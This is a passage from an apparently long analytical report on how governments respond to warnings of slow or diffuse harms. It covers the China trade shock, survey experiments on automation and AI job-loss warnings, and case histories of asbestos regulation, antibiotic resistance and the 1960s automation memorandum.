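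Imports also rise when Americans buy more furniture, but that helps American factories too, which would hide some of the harm. To isolate the part that came from China's growing capacity, Autor and colleagues used the growth of Chinese imports in eight other rich countries, including Germany and Japan, to predict the growth in the United States. If China sells more furniture in all of these countries at once, the most likely cause is in China. The method could still fail if demand changed in the same way in all of them, or if automation weakened their factories at the same time. Autor and colleagues also checked whether places that later faced heavy Chinese competition had already been losing factory jobs faster in the 1970s and 1980s, and found little sign of it.

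For each additional 1,000 dollars of imports per worker over a decade, the share of working-age people with a manufacturing job fell by about 0.6 percentage points. The study attributed only 48 per cent of the rise in imports to changes in China, and counted only that part. By this estimate, Chinese competition eliminated 548,000 manufacturing jobs between 1990 and 2000 and another 982,000 between 2000 and 2007. These losses account for about a fifth of the fall in manufacturing's share of employment over the period, or 44 per cent if the whole rise in imports is counted.

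The regional comparison shows how much more the exposed places lost than the sheltered ones. Estimating a national total from it requires assuming that the sheltered places did not gain factory jobs in return. Autor and colleagues think a national loss is plausible because the United States imported far more from China than it exported there. According to an essay from AEI, a Washington think tank, people have widely misunderstood their research. It would certainly be a misreading to treat 1.5 million lost factory jobs as the net effect of trade on the whole economy, since consumers got lower prices and firms got cheaper parts. In *The China Syndrome*, Autor and colleagues themselves expect the overall gains from trade to be positive.

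Many of those who lost work did not find it elsewhere. The population of the exposed places did not fall significantly, and people who stopped looking for work made up about three-quarters of the fall in employment there. Employment fell nearly three times as much among people without any college education as among those with some. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) finds that import growth levelled off in 2010 but that the exposed places still had lower employment and incomes in 2019.

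Few economists had warned of losses on this scale. Trade theory identified low-wage countries as a likely source of disruption, but in 1991 they still supplied only 9 per cent of American manufacturing imports, and researchers had mostly blamed rising wage inequality on other causes, such as new technology. In *The China shock*, a later review, Autor, Dorn and Hanson write that the episode challenged much of what economists believed about how labour markets adjust. The case therefore tests how a government responds to a slow harm rather than to a warning. The losses were also concentrated in particular towns, so it isn't a clean example of a diffuse harm. By Olson's logic those towns had good reason to organise, although they faced importers who also had a lot at stake.

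### Which programmes paid

The federal government already had a scheme, Trade Adjustment Assistance, to give temporary support to workers who lose their jobs because of foreign trade. Autor and colleagues estimated how much payments to residents under this and other schemes rose for every 1,000 dollars of additional imports per worker.

| Programme | Extra dollars a year per resident | Share of all extra payments |
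|---|---|---|
| Medical benefits, mainly Medicare and Medicaid | 18.27 | 32% |
| Social Security retirement benefits | 10.00 | 17% |
| Social Security disability benefits | 8.40 | 15% |
| Federal income assistance | 7.20 | 12% |
| Education and training assistance | 3.71 | 6% |
| Unemployment benefits | 3.42 | 6% |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance | 0.23 | 0.4% |
| All payments to individuals, including other programmes | 57.73 | 100% |

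Medical, retirement and disability benefits together rose by about 160 times as much as Trade Adjustment Assistance. The medical and retirement figures are imprecise, and neither is statistically different from zero at the 5 per cent level. The disability figure is much more precise, and it alone is more than 36 times as large as the figure for Trade Adjustment Assistance. That last figure is also rough, because it is based on state totals divided among places in proportion to unemployment payments.

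The trade scheme grew by about 15 per cent for each 1,000 dollars of imports per worker, proportionally faster than any other programme. But it started from almost nothing, and even in 2007 it paid out only about 2 dollars per American. Some of the harm also fell on people the scheme was not designed for. Outside manufacturing, wages fell and people without a college education lost jobs, probably because laid-off factory workers had less to spend locally and were looking for the same jobs.

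About one in ten of those who lost work went on to receive disability benefits, which most recipients keep until they retire or die. Those benefits are for people who can show that a disability prevents them from working, but in practice they also partly served as support for people who had lost their jobs. All the extra payments together replaced only a small part of the lost income. They came to 58 dollars per resident, while wages and salaries fell by about 549 dollars a year per working-age adult.

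This response is hard to place on the scale from no action to an enforced rule. Public money reached the exposed towns, but most of it came from general programmes that pay anyone who qualifies. The payments could therefore rise without anyone in government noticing the effect of Chinese imports or deciding to act on it.

### Motives that the figures cannot separate

County returns would look the same whether voters didn't care about preparedness, hadn't heard of it or expected officials to waste the money. They also can't show who changed their vote, so the extra votes after a flood may have come from people who received cheques or from neighbours who approved of the help.

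Officials' motives are just as hard to infer from spending. A president who believed preparedness was useless would spend little on it, and so would one who knew each dollar spent on it was worth 15 but expected no credit. Anderson and colleagues got better evidence of motives by asking legislators. Politicians have reasons to slant their answers, but they are unlikely to have invented the admission that they respond less to voters on preparedness, because it is unflattering.

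Trade Adjustment Assistance may have paid so little because Congress kept it small, because few workers applied, or because the rules excluded most of those who did. The amounts paid are consistent with all three explanations, and telling them apart would require records of applications, refusals and budget decisions.

*The China Syndrome* came out in 2013, six years after the period it covers ended. An official in 2003 could see factories closing but had no good estimate of how many had closed because of China. The small payments before 2007 are therefore poor evidence that anyone knowingly ignored the loss of 1.5 million jobs. Congress's actions after 2013 would be a better test of its motives, but the payment figures stop in 2007.

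## Survey experiments: what people do when they are warned

A randomised survey experiment comes closer than spending records to showing what voters would have wanted if someone had warned them. Researchers recruit a large sample, randomly choose who reads a warning, and then ask everyone the same questions. Random selection gives readers and non-readers about the same mix of incomes, politics and worries. If the readers want more policy than the non-readers, the cause is either the warning or chance, and chance matters less as the sample grows.

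Studies without random assignment can easily overstate the effect of fear. Golin and Rauh (2023), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, asked 4,284 American workers how likely they were to lose their job to machines within ten years. Among those who read no warning, workers who saw no risk wanted an average income tax rate below 15 per cent, while workers who felt certain to lose their job wanted about a third. But fear may not be the cause of this gap, since people who find change difficult may both fear machines and want a bigger welfare state. When Golin and Rauh gave randomly chosen workers a risk figure for their occupation, the tax rate they wanted rose by only 1.9 percentage points for every 100 points by which the figure exceeded their own guess. That is about a tenth of the gap between workers who saw no risk and those who felt certain to lose their job, although some workers may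 not have believed the figure.

### Living through disasters and learning what prevention saves

In *Ready When the Big One Comes*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide 100 million dollars of public money between disaster preparedness and relief. Without any extra information, the median respondent put about 48 million into preparedness. Experience of disasters made little difference. People whose households had suffered most in the past ten years gave preparedness about 0.6 million dollars more (± 1.9 million) than those whose households had suffered least. County records of damage and injuries gave much the same results. Patience was a better predictor, with the most patient people giving preparedness about 2 million more than the least patient.

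These findings are correlations, because floods were not randomly assigned. If people who worry little about floods are more willing to live beside a river, the comparison would understate the effect of experiencing a flood.

Bechtel and Mannino randomised information about the advantages of preparedness. A third of the sample read that more investment beforehand could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from 100 billion dollars to 7 billion. The control group put 44.4 million dollars into preparedness, and this group put in 5.25 million more, a rise of 12 per cent. Republicans and Democrats reacted about equally. Another third read about the kinds of relief a government can offer, and they answered much as the control group did. Readers of the Katrina passage were also told explicitly that preparedness costs much less than relief, yet they still left half the money in relief. That may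 be sensible, since some disasters will happen however well a country prepares.

A second experiment varied the price of a dam. Respondents imagined a town whose river flooded once every ten years and a dam that would reduce the damage by $20 million. Average support, on a scale that ran to 100, was about 63 when the dam cost $14 million and about 68 when it cost $2 million. Respondents did care about the price, but cutting it to a seventh raised support surprisingly little.

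The experiment can't show whether experts should talk less about how bad a harm will be and more about what prevention saves. Every group first read the same opening about the damage disasters do, and no group read a more alarming account of the harm that could be compared with the Katrina passage.

### Warnings about jobs

The political scientist Baobao Zhang reported three experiments on workplace automation in 2019. According to a short notice by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, raising awareness of automation neither reduced people's opposition to globalisation nor increased their support for policies to prepare workers. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine*, add that the information Zhang gave people, whether about jobs in general or their own, did change their beliefs about automation.

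People warned that AI could soon replace workers were no more anxious than people given a distant date, in an experiment that Zhang and Anil Menon ran in March 2024 with 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to be able to replace workers from software engineers to nurses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a control group read no forecast. *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a summary by Menon's university, UC Merced, reports that the three groups taken together worried slightly more about unemployment than the control group. Taken separately, only the 2060 group worried significantly more than the control group, perhaps because that forecast seemed more believable. Support for retraining or a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, did not meaningfully change in any group.

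This experiment could have missed a modest effect. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, the margin of error for the difference between two such groups is nearly 6 percentage points.

Golin and Rauh got a different result. They showed half the workers in their sample a job-loss figure for their occupation, next to their own guess. They told some of these workers that the figure came from economists at Oxford and others that it came from people in similar jobs. In fact, it was always the average of guesses other workers had made in 2020, so it doesn't measure the real risk. The supposed source made no significant difference to how people reacted.

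Workers whose figure was at least 50 points above their own guess wanted an average income tax about 4 points higher, and a much larger basic income. They also became about 9 points more likely to say they would join a union, but no more willing to retrain or change occupation. A reassuring figure had no clear effect on the taxes people wanted.

The conflict with Zhang is smaller than it looks. The figures were on average only 2.4 points above the workers' own guesses, so the good and bad news nearly cancelled out. If we compare everyone who saw a figure with everyone who didn't, support for redistribution rose by only about 0.06 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. An experiment that reported only this average would probably have concluded that the warning did nothing. (The larger effects need some caution too, because chance decided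 who saw a figure but not who found it shocking. The people who got very bad news were those who had felt safe.)

### What people believed beforehand

The same problem with averages arises when researchers reassure people instead of warning them. In *The End of Work Feels Near*, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022) surveyed 5,147 people and told some of them that digital technology need not reduce employment, citing a study of robots in 17 countries. This reduced worry about rising unemployment by 0.15 standard deviations but did not change average demand for policy.

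After reading the message, people who already expected technology to make human work more valuable wanted less government intervention, while people with neutral expectations wanted somewhat more. Pessimists became less worried about unemployment but wanted as much intervention as before. Arntz and colleagues suggest that reassurance may make a problem seem less urgent but also easier for a government to solve. If they are right, a frightening warning could backfire with some people by persuading them that nothing will help, though this experiment did not test one.

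Magistro, Loewen and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, tested one-sided and balanced warnings on 8,033 people. One group read a news story in which up to 150 workers at a firm would lose their jobs to new technology. A second group read that some jobs would go, others would appear and prices might fall. A third saw tables that put numbers on all three effects. People who read only about the losses rated the fairness of the firm's decision 3.23 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.68 among those who read the balanced account without numbers and 3.37 among those who saw the tables.

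Support for eight possible government responses was about the same in all three groups, and retraining was the most popular in each. The experiment had no control group that read nothing, so it can't show whether the story about job losses raised support for policy, but it does show that adding the benefits didn't lower that support.

Prices affected people's sense of fairness more than jobs or wages did. The average fairness rating was 3.52 when the product became 50 per cent cheaper and 3.19 when its price stayed the same. This matters for labour displacement because its gains are diffuse. Everyone who buys the product saves a little, while a few workers lose a great deal, the reverse of what happened with leaded petrol.

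### Someone to blame

Job losses from imports are easier to get angry about than job losses from automation, because workers can blame a foreign country. The economists Rafael Di Tella and Dani Rodrik compared the two in a survey experiment, published in 2020, that asked people to react to job losses from several causes. As Magistro and colleagues summarise it, both trade and automation made people want more protection from imports, but trade had the stronger effect. Neither made people want more of other kinds of government support.

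Automation raised demand for import barriers even though a tariff does not stop a factory from buying robots. People may prefer a remedy that puts the cost on outsiders, or they may simply want to help the factory and see a tariff as the most familiar way to do it.

Comparing trade with technology doesn't isolate the effect of blame, because the two differ in other ways. People may see technical progress as unstoppable, or as something they want. A better test keeps the cause of the job losses the same and changes only who is at fault. Di Tella and Rodrik provide some evidence of this kind, because people in their study objected more to trade with countries that had a record of serious labour abuses. Magistro and colleagues also describe a British experiment by Jeffrey, in which politicised language about automation led more people to think the resulting inequality was unfair, which raised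 support for redistribution. Simulated automation shocks alone did not raise that support.

Blame may also affect how much support candidates' promises win. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Borwein and colleagues, which found that promises to protect workers win less support when the threat is automation than when it is offshoring, the movement of jobs abroad. Together, these results make it plausible that a harm without an obvious culprit gets a weaker response. But they are all about jobs, and people might react differently to losing control over institutions.

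### From an opinion to a signature

Battiston and colleagues also ran the largest of these experiments on automation and AI, with 11,418 people. They randomly assigned people to read a pessimistic, optimistic or balanced statement by an invented politician, or no statement. Among those who read no statement, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

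The extra demand was vague. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for redistribution, regulation and education by similar amounts. A politician could learn from these results that alarm makes voters want action, but would learn little about which policies they want.

The researchers then invited people to sign one of three petitions on Change.org. The pessimistic statement did not make people significantly more willing to sign, and the other two made them about 3 points less willing. Across the whole sample, about 43 per cent said they would sign a petition and about 3 per cent did, or roughly one in 14 of those who had said yes. Inconvenience probably explains some of that gap, because the polling company allowed the link to Change.org only at the end of the survey.

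The effects on opinion did not last either. About two months later, Battiston and colleagues resurveyed 2,991 of the same people and found no difference between the groups in the policies they wanted. The smaller sample could have hidden a small lasting effect. An American presidential election and the collapse of a German government had also given people other things to think about.

Most people may have wanted action before anyone warned them. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States, and found strong support for regulating AI in all seven countries. When respondents chose between pairs of hypothetical proposals, those that put safety first beat those that put innovation first by 12 percentage points. Respondents rated even the less popular options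 above the midpoint of the scale.

Where support is that high, a warning can persuade few more people. It could still lead supporters to rank the issue above others or to base their vote on it. Asking people whether they agree with regulation would not detect such a change, though the change may be what an official most needs to know about.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Where and when | What people read or did | Effect on the policies they wanted |
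|---|---|---|---|
| Arntz and colleagues | United States and Germany, 2019 | Reassurance about total employment | None on average, but opposite effects on optimists and neutrals |
| Magistro and colleagues | Australia, Canada, Britain and United States, 2022 | Job losses, with or without the benefits | No difference between groups |
| Golin and Rauh | United States, 2022 | A risk figure for their own occupation | Higher taxes and benefits after a bad surprise |
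| Haslberger and colleagues | Britain, 2023 | Did work tasks with ChatGPT | More support for social policy |
| Menon and Zhang | United States, 2024 | A date for transformative AI | No meaningful change |
| Battiston and colleagues | United States, Germany and Italy, 2024 | A politician's statement | More demand for intervention, no longer detectable after two months |

Neither the survey date nor the country explains the pattern well. Golin and Rauh collected their answers in the spring of 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, as did Magistro and colleagues, but the two groups got different results. Battiston and colleagues found much the same reactions in three countries with very different institutions.

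Whether the information is personal seems a more promising explanation. Golin and Rauh gave workers a figure about their own occupation, while Menon and Zhang gave a forecast about jobs in general. Battiston and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Anelli and colleagues showed workers videos of a language model doing the main task of their occupation. The videos affected support for an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. But Zhang's job-specific information changed no policy views, and Battiston and colleagues' general statements did change people's demand for intervention.

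People also don't always need to fear for themselves to support a policy. Haslberger and colleagues recruited 1,041 British adults who had ChatGPT accounts and encouraged about half of them to use it for three tasks, such as improving an email about a dispute at work. Those who used it felt no more likely to lose their jobs, liked AI better and were less keen on government limits to its use, but they wanted more generous social policy. The researchers' explanation is that users expected to do well themselves but worried about other people. They thought of this after registering their predictions, so it has weaker support than a prediction that came true.

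The gap between the information and what people already believed explains more. This fits Golin and Rauh's finding that big unpleasant surprises had the largest effects. It also fits the result of a second message tested by Arntz and colleagues, which explained that robots shift work from unskilled to skilled people. The message changed little, and about nine in ten people already expected automation to affect workers unequally. Surprise can't be the whole explanation, though, because Zhang's respondents changed their beliefs about automation and still wanted the same policies.

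The wording of the question probably matters too. Respondents can easily agree that politicians should intervene, but choosing a basic income or a tax on robots means taking a side on questions that people have often already settled for reasons unrelated to AI. A warning about AI gives someone who dislikes high taxes a new reason to want them, but their old objections remain.

### What a few minutes of reading can test

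None of these respondents had to pay the taxes they asked for, and the petition suggests that people who say they will act may not make even a small effort to do so. The warnings were also brief, and in most cases no opponent answered them. Battiston and colleagues required people to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing. Newspaper readers can skip a warning, so a real one of the same length would probably have less effect.

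Outside experiments, however, people hear warnings repeatedly. The control groups had been hearing about robots and jobs for years before the survey, so the experiments measure the effect of one more warning, not all the earlier ones. A long campaign could therefore have changed opinion a great deal even though the experiments find small effects. To test that, researchers would need to repeat a warning to the same people over months and compare them with a group that heard much less about it, which is hard to arrange for a subject in the news.

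The experiments also tested only the public. Battiston and colleagues argue that politicians are cautious about AI because raising the subject does not mobilise voters. Their petition results are consistent with that, but they observed only voters and inferred the politicians' reasons. To find out how officials respond, researchers would need to run an experiment in which they warn officials, then record the bills those officials sponsor and the money they vote for.

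## Case histories: asbestos, antibiotic resistance and the automation warnings of the 1960s

Archives record what some officials did after a warning, sometimes over a century, which is longer than any experiment could follow them. The European Environment Agency gathered such records in its two *Late lessons* volumes. For the 2001 volume, it asked specialists to write 14 histories of hazards, from overfishing to X-rays. Each author had to date the early warnings, trace how people used or ignored them, and set out the costs, benefits and lessons. For the 2013 volume, the agency gave its authors seven questions to make the chapters more consistent, and other specialists reviewed the drafts.

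Besides the novelty of the problems and opposition from companies, both volumes describe financial causes of delay. Prevention costs money now, but its benefits come later. A harmful product also looks cheap because its price leaves out the damage, so substitutes struggle to compete. A company that has paid for an expensive plant wants its money back before it changes anything. Scientists can also add to the delay. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, a chapter of the 2013 volume, criticises researchers who wait for very strong evidence before they accept that something causes harm.

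The preface to the 2001 volume suggests that a lack of political will mattered even more than a lack of trustworthy information. If that is right, better warnings would help only a little. Asbestos is a useful test because British officials had little information in 1906 and plenty by 1964.

### Asbestos from 1898 to 1964

Breathing the dust of asbestos, a fire-resistant material, can cause asbestosis (scarring of the lungs), lung cancer or mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that usually kills within a year of diagnosis. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that the dust was injuring workers. A government medical inspector had examined it under a microscope and seen sharp, glass-like particles. Two more women inspectors made similar reports in 1909 and 1910. Gee and Greenberg write in *Asbestos*, a chapter of the 2001 volume,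 that policymakers and politicians received these reports but that nobody refuted or acted on them.

In 1906 a London doctor, Montague Murray, told a government inquiry into industrial diseases about a patient who had worked with asbestos for 14 years. The man said ten people had worked in his room when he started and the other nine had died at around thirty. Murray had only the man's word for this, and he added that factories were now said to be controlling the dust. The inquiry left asbestos off its list of industrial diseases. In the same year a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work, also with little effect.

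An asbestos ban in 1906 would have had very little evidence behind it. But finding out what had happened to nine people from one room would have taken little effort, and nobody tried. The decision not to investigate is much harder to defend than the decision not to ban, as is also true of leaded petrol after 1926.

In 1917 Britain's Factory Department found that the evidence on asbestos did not justify further action, but by 1918 insurance companies in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers. The insurers may have acted on less evidence because they would have had to pay for the deaths.

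The government did not investigate until 1928, after medical journals had reported several more deaths. Its inspectors examined 363 workers and found asbestosis in a quarter of them, and in two-thirds of those with 20 years or more in the job. These figures were probably too low, because the sample excluded workers who had left because they were ill. In 1931, 33 years after Deane's report, the government introduced the world's first binding rules on asbestos dust. It barely enforced them, bringing only two prosecutions by 1968.

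The 1931 rules also covered only parts of the manufacturing process. Workers who cut and fitted insulation on building sites and in shipyards had no such protection, though they often breathed more dust. Olson's theory would predict this, because factory workers can organise more easily than people scattered over many sites. A simpler explanation is that the inspectors were responsible for factories.

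### Who paid for doubt about asbestos

Turner Brothers, a large British manufacturer, investigated cancer among its own workers three times and found nothing. Its company doctor later admitted that his knowledge of statistics was "nil". In 1953 the company asked an independent epidemiologist, Richard Doll, to investigate. He found that people exposed to asbestos for 20 years or more had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. The directors tried to suppress the result, but Doll published it in 1955. Another 30 years passed before the government would compensate workers for lung cancer caused by asbestos, and then only if they also had asbestosis.

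In the United States, the physician Irving Selikoff was refused access to company records, so he used trade union records instead. Of 392 insulation and other workers with at least 20 years of exposure, 339 had asbestosis. A representative of an industry institute called him a "disturbing sore thumb". But unions did not always support people who gave warnings. When a freelance investigator told Britain's Trades Union Congress in 1932 about cancer in asbestos workers, its medical adviser suggested paying him a small fee to get rid of him. Gee and Greenberg point out that workers needed their jobs as much as employers needed their profits.

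Some of the doubt was honest, because asbestos diseases develop slowly. Lung cancer typically appears 20 to 25 years after someone first breathes the dust, so Doll's 1955 results described people who had started work by about 1935. The company could truthfully reply that its factory had become cleaner since then. Nobody could know whether the cleaner factory was safe until the late 1970s, and by then it would have changed again. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". In 1964 researchers presented a follow-up of the same factory as support for the view that the danger might have gone completely, but too little time had passed to tell.

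Smoking made it harder to identify asbestos as a cause of lung cancer. In one large study, asbestos alone multiplied the risk of lung cancer by five, smoking alone by ten, and the two together by more than 50. As more people smoked, a company could blame more of the cancers on cigarettes. Healthy retirees also misled managers and workers, who saw them at the annual pensioners' party but did not see the people who had died of asbestosis. Deane had described this mistake in 1898 and explained that only statistics comparing death rates could correct it.

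Studies of mesothelioma removed most of the remaining doubt about the dangers of asbestos. In 1960 doctors in South Africa published a study of 47 cases, and all but two of the patients had been exposed to asbestos, some of them as children playing on waste dumps. A few months of exposure seemed to be enough to cause the disease. A study in London then found that many patients had lived with an asbestos worker or within half a mile of an asbestos factory. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma.

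After that date, lack of information can't explain the delay in Britain. A 1969 limit on factory dust took no account of cancer. A committee of inquiry reported in 1979, but the government carried out its recommendations only after a 1982 television documentary. The film followed Alice Jefferson, a 47-year-old woman dying of mesothelioma after working at an asbestos plant for a few months. This fits Kingdon's account of policy windows well, since a workable proposal had been ready for three years when the documentary drew public attention. Britain adopted a full ban in 1998, which took effect in 1999.

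Asbestos insulated boilers and slowed fires, and in 1967 the medical journal *The Lancet* suggested that it could save more lives than it endangered. But the journal offered little evidence that asbestos was irreplaceable, and some American oil refineries had been using mineral wool since the 1940s. A study done for Greenpeace Netherlands estimated that a Dutch ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have prevented 34,000 of an expected 52,600 cases. Greenpeace has an interest in a high figure, but asbestos diseases take so long to appear that most of the harm was plausibly still preventable in 1965.

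### The American ban that a court struck down

The World Health Organization's cancer agency had concluded by 1986 that all three commercial types of asbestos cause cancer. In 1989 EPA issued a rule to phase out most uses of asbestos in the United States, but a federal appeals court struck down most of the rule in 1991. Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA To Reconsider Asbestos Part 1 Risk Management Rule Following Legal Challenge* (2025) explains that the law required the agency to choose the "least burdensome" way of controlling a risk, and the judges held that EPA had not shown it had done so. Many uses stayed legal because of the statute's wording, even though EPA had believed the warning and acted on it.

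Congress removed the "least burdensome" test in 2016. In March 2024, EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, or white asbestos, the only type that American companies still used. By then, only three companies still used asbestos in manufacturing (Borst, 2026, *Chemical company drops challenge to EPA asbestos ban*). One of them, Olin, had warned in 2022 that a ban would tighten the supply of chlorine, which is used to treat drinking water. *EPA Seeks Delay to Potentially Overturn Chrysotile Asbestos Ban* (Chemical Processing, 2025) reports that Olin had already closed some of its capacity.

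Under a new administration, EPA told the court in June 2025 that it would spend about 30 months reconsidering the ban. Three weeks later it abandoned that plan, according to E&E News' *EPA upholds Biden-era asbestos ban*. Olin dropped its lawsuit in May 2026. The appeals court then dismissed the remaining challenges because none of the industry groups, unions or campaigners had shown that they were entitled to sue, according to the National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA’s Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing* (2026).

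The ban therefore stands, but no court has decided whether it was lawful. Mondaq's *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA's TSCA Risk Management Rule For Methylene Chloride* reports that the same appeals court, in a separate case about a solvent, held that this law does not authorise anything like a precautionary principle. That ruling may make it harder for EPA to ban the next substance. The Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization, a campaign group, notes in *Major Industry Petitioners Withdraw Key Scientific Challenge in Asbestos Litigation* (2026) that the 2024 rule also leaves out asbestos already in homes, schools and workplaces.

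### Antibiotic resistance: early action and a large exception

Officials acted on the danger of antibiotic resistance within two years of the most famous warning about it. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, said in his 1945 Nobel lecture that people might one day buy the drug in shops, take too little and breed resistant microbes. In 1947 the British government consulted Fleming and three other scientists, who agreed that unrestricted sale would be dangerous, and Parliament passed a law to control sales. One member objected that controlling a medicine that was not a poison was a new step. By 1953 the United States had also made antibiotics prescription-only, partly because of resistance. Stewart (2023), in *Alexander Fleming, Antibiotic Resistance, and Relevant Lessons for the Mitigation of Risk*, cites this history as evidence that policymakers can sometimes act on a threat that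 lies mostly in the future.

Requiring prescriptions for penicillin was easier than regulating asbestos. Researchers had produced resistance in the laboratory in 1942, so they didn't need to wait 20 years for results. Fleming was a celebrity. Manufacturers could still sell penicillin through doctors, so the law cost them much less than a ban would have.

Then in 1949 researchers discovered by accident that antibiotics make farm animals grow faster. The United States licensed them for animal feed in 1951. Britain followed in 1953, even though members of Parliament seem to have known about the risk, and one asked whether they had "all gone mad". The decision made a large exception to a binding rule that Parliament had passed within the previous six years.

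Stewart leaves open whether this was a misjudgement, a reasonable balance of risks or a victory for short-term profit. There was a case for optimism in the early 1950s, because companies were discovering new antibiotics so quickly that a resistant infection could usually be treated with a different drug. In 1948 the bacteriologist Amalia Voureka had also found that some resistant bacteria could become treatable again. But few people were checking whether the optimism was justified. Research interest fell in the 1950s, and apparently nobody measured how common resistant strains were outside hospitals until 1957. By the late 1960s, when discoveries slowed, more than 80 per cent of infections with the common bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* resisted penicillin, both inside and outside hospitals.

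Fleming's warning was also narrower than the problem. He worried about ignorant patients taking too little, and the laws of the 1940s and 1950s addressed that by putting doctors in charge of access, but did nothing about doctors who prescribe too much. Martin Llewelyn and colleagues argued in the *BMJ* in 2017 that taking antibiotics for longer than necessary causes more resistance than stopping early. The American public health agency estimates that close to half of antibiotic use outside hospitals is unnecessary or wrong in some way.

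Antibiotic overuse can persist without anyone being deceived. A patient who takes an unnecessary antibiotic gets some reassurance and a small chance of benefit, while the resistance it encourages mostly harms other people later. A farmer who gives up antibiotic growth promoters alone has higher costs than the neighbours. If all farmers give them up together, none is put at a disadvantage and meat becomes slightly more expensive. Voluntary restraint is therefore hard to sustain, but even farmers who would not stop on their own may accept a rule that applies to everyone.

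In 1969 a British government committee under the biologist Michael Swann concluded that antibiotics in feed were contributing to resistance and recommended a partial ban, which Britain introduced in the early 1970s. Sweden banned all antibiotic growth promoters in 1986, and the European Union did so from 2006. Since January 2022 EU law has also forbidden farmers to use antibiotics routinely, for example to make up for poor hygiene.

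In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed in 1977 to withdraw its approval for penicillin and most uses of tetracyclines in feed, but it never held the hearings and dropped the plan in 2011. It then asked drug companies to stop labelling medically important antibiotics for growth promotion. They all agreed, and since 2017 that use has been illegal because no label permits it. Sales of these drugs for farm animals fell by about a third in 2017. This voluntary measure achieved far more than the 1927 limit on leaded petrol, perhaps because it became legally binding. However, vets can still prescribe the same drugs to prevent disease in healthy animals, so a farm can sometimes continue the same use by describing it as disease prevention.

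Warnings about antibiotic resistance were partly heeded. Stewart thinks the early rules and later corrections helped to avoid a worst case for several decades. Resistant infections still contribute to more than 35,000 deaths a year in the United States alone. One could say the warnings succeeded in 1947, or that they have been failing since 1953.

### The automation warnings of the 1960s

In March 1964 a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. The three revolutions were in weapons, civil rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The group expected cybernation to produce almost unlimited goods with less and less human labour. Since most people depended on a job for their income, the group wanted the government to guarantee everyone an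 adequate income whether or not they worked.

The fear had some basis, as American unemployment had averaged more than 5 per cent every year since 1958. But many economists, including the president's advisers, blamed too little spending in the economy. If they were right, more spending would reduce unemployment, whereas if machines had made workers unnecessary, factories would meet the extra demand without hiring many people.

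Johnson had signed a large tax cut a month before the memorandum, and spending on the Vietnam War soon added to demand. Unemployment fell from 5.7 per cent in 1963 to 3.8 per cent in 1966 and 3.5 per cent in 1969. The war makes it hard to say how much of this fall the tax cut caused, but employers clearly still needed workers.

In August 1964 Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. Its members included the economist Robert Solow, the union leader Walter Reuther and the head of IBM, Thomas Watson Jr. Their report of February 1966, *Technology and the American Economy*, checked the memorandum's claim of a new era against productivity figures. Outside farming, output per hour had grown by about 2 per cent a year before the Second World War and by about 2.5 per cent after it. The commission wrote that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". It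 accepted that technical change had become faster, but not that it had broken with the past.

The commission still thought that people who lost their jobs to machines needed help, and its list of recommendations was long.

| What the commission recommended | What followed |
|---|---|
| Tax and spending policies that keep unemployment low | Already under way; unemployment averaged less than 4 per cent from 1966 to 1969 |
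| Public jobs for people who could not find work, about 500,000 to begin with | Congress paid for public jobs from 1971 and ended them in the early 1980s |
| Serious study of a minimum income for families | Experiments from 1968; a bill passed the House of Representatives in 1970 but not the Senate |
| Free education for two years beyond high school | Federal grants for poorer students from 1972, but no general right |
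| A national computer system to match people with jobs | Local computerised job banks from the late 1960s |

The response to the warning itself was an inquiry. Congress later passed some binding laws in the same areas, but mostly to fight poverty or recession, so crediting them to the memorandum would be misleading.

The government was right to wait on the largest question. The memorandum described the change as already under way, so its defenders can't say it was merely early. A guaranteed income adopted in 1964 would have been a very expensive answer to mass unemployment that did not come. Waiting also risked little lasting harm, because Congress could have started paying people within a year or two if unemployment had soared, whereas no government can remove asbestos from lungs. Meanwhile, the commission collected the evidence that would have shown whether to worry, at a tiny fraction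 of the cost of a guaranteed income.

The good outcome does not justify all of Congress's inaction. Retraining and job matching would have helped displaced workers even in a booming economy, and the commission recommended them for that reason, not because it expected jobs to disappear. When Chinese imports closed factories a generation later, the country still had no general income floor, and some people who lost their jobs ended up on disability benefits instead.

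The memorandum is an example of the false warnings that officials mostly ignored and that the *Late lessons* volumes leave out. It shows that delay is not necessarily a mistake just because eminent people have made a bleak forecast. Pauling was a great chemist but had no special knowledge of labour markets. Deane knew much less science, but she had inspected the factories.

### Counting false alarms

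For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 alleged false alarms by searching the literature and interviewing experts. Most came from a few books and websites by critics of needless regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had taken measures against the suspected danger and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the danger did not exist.

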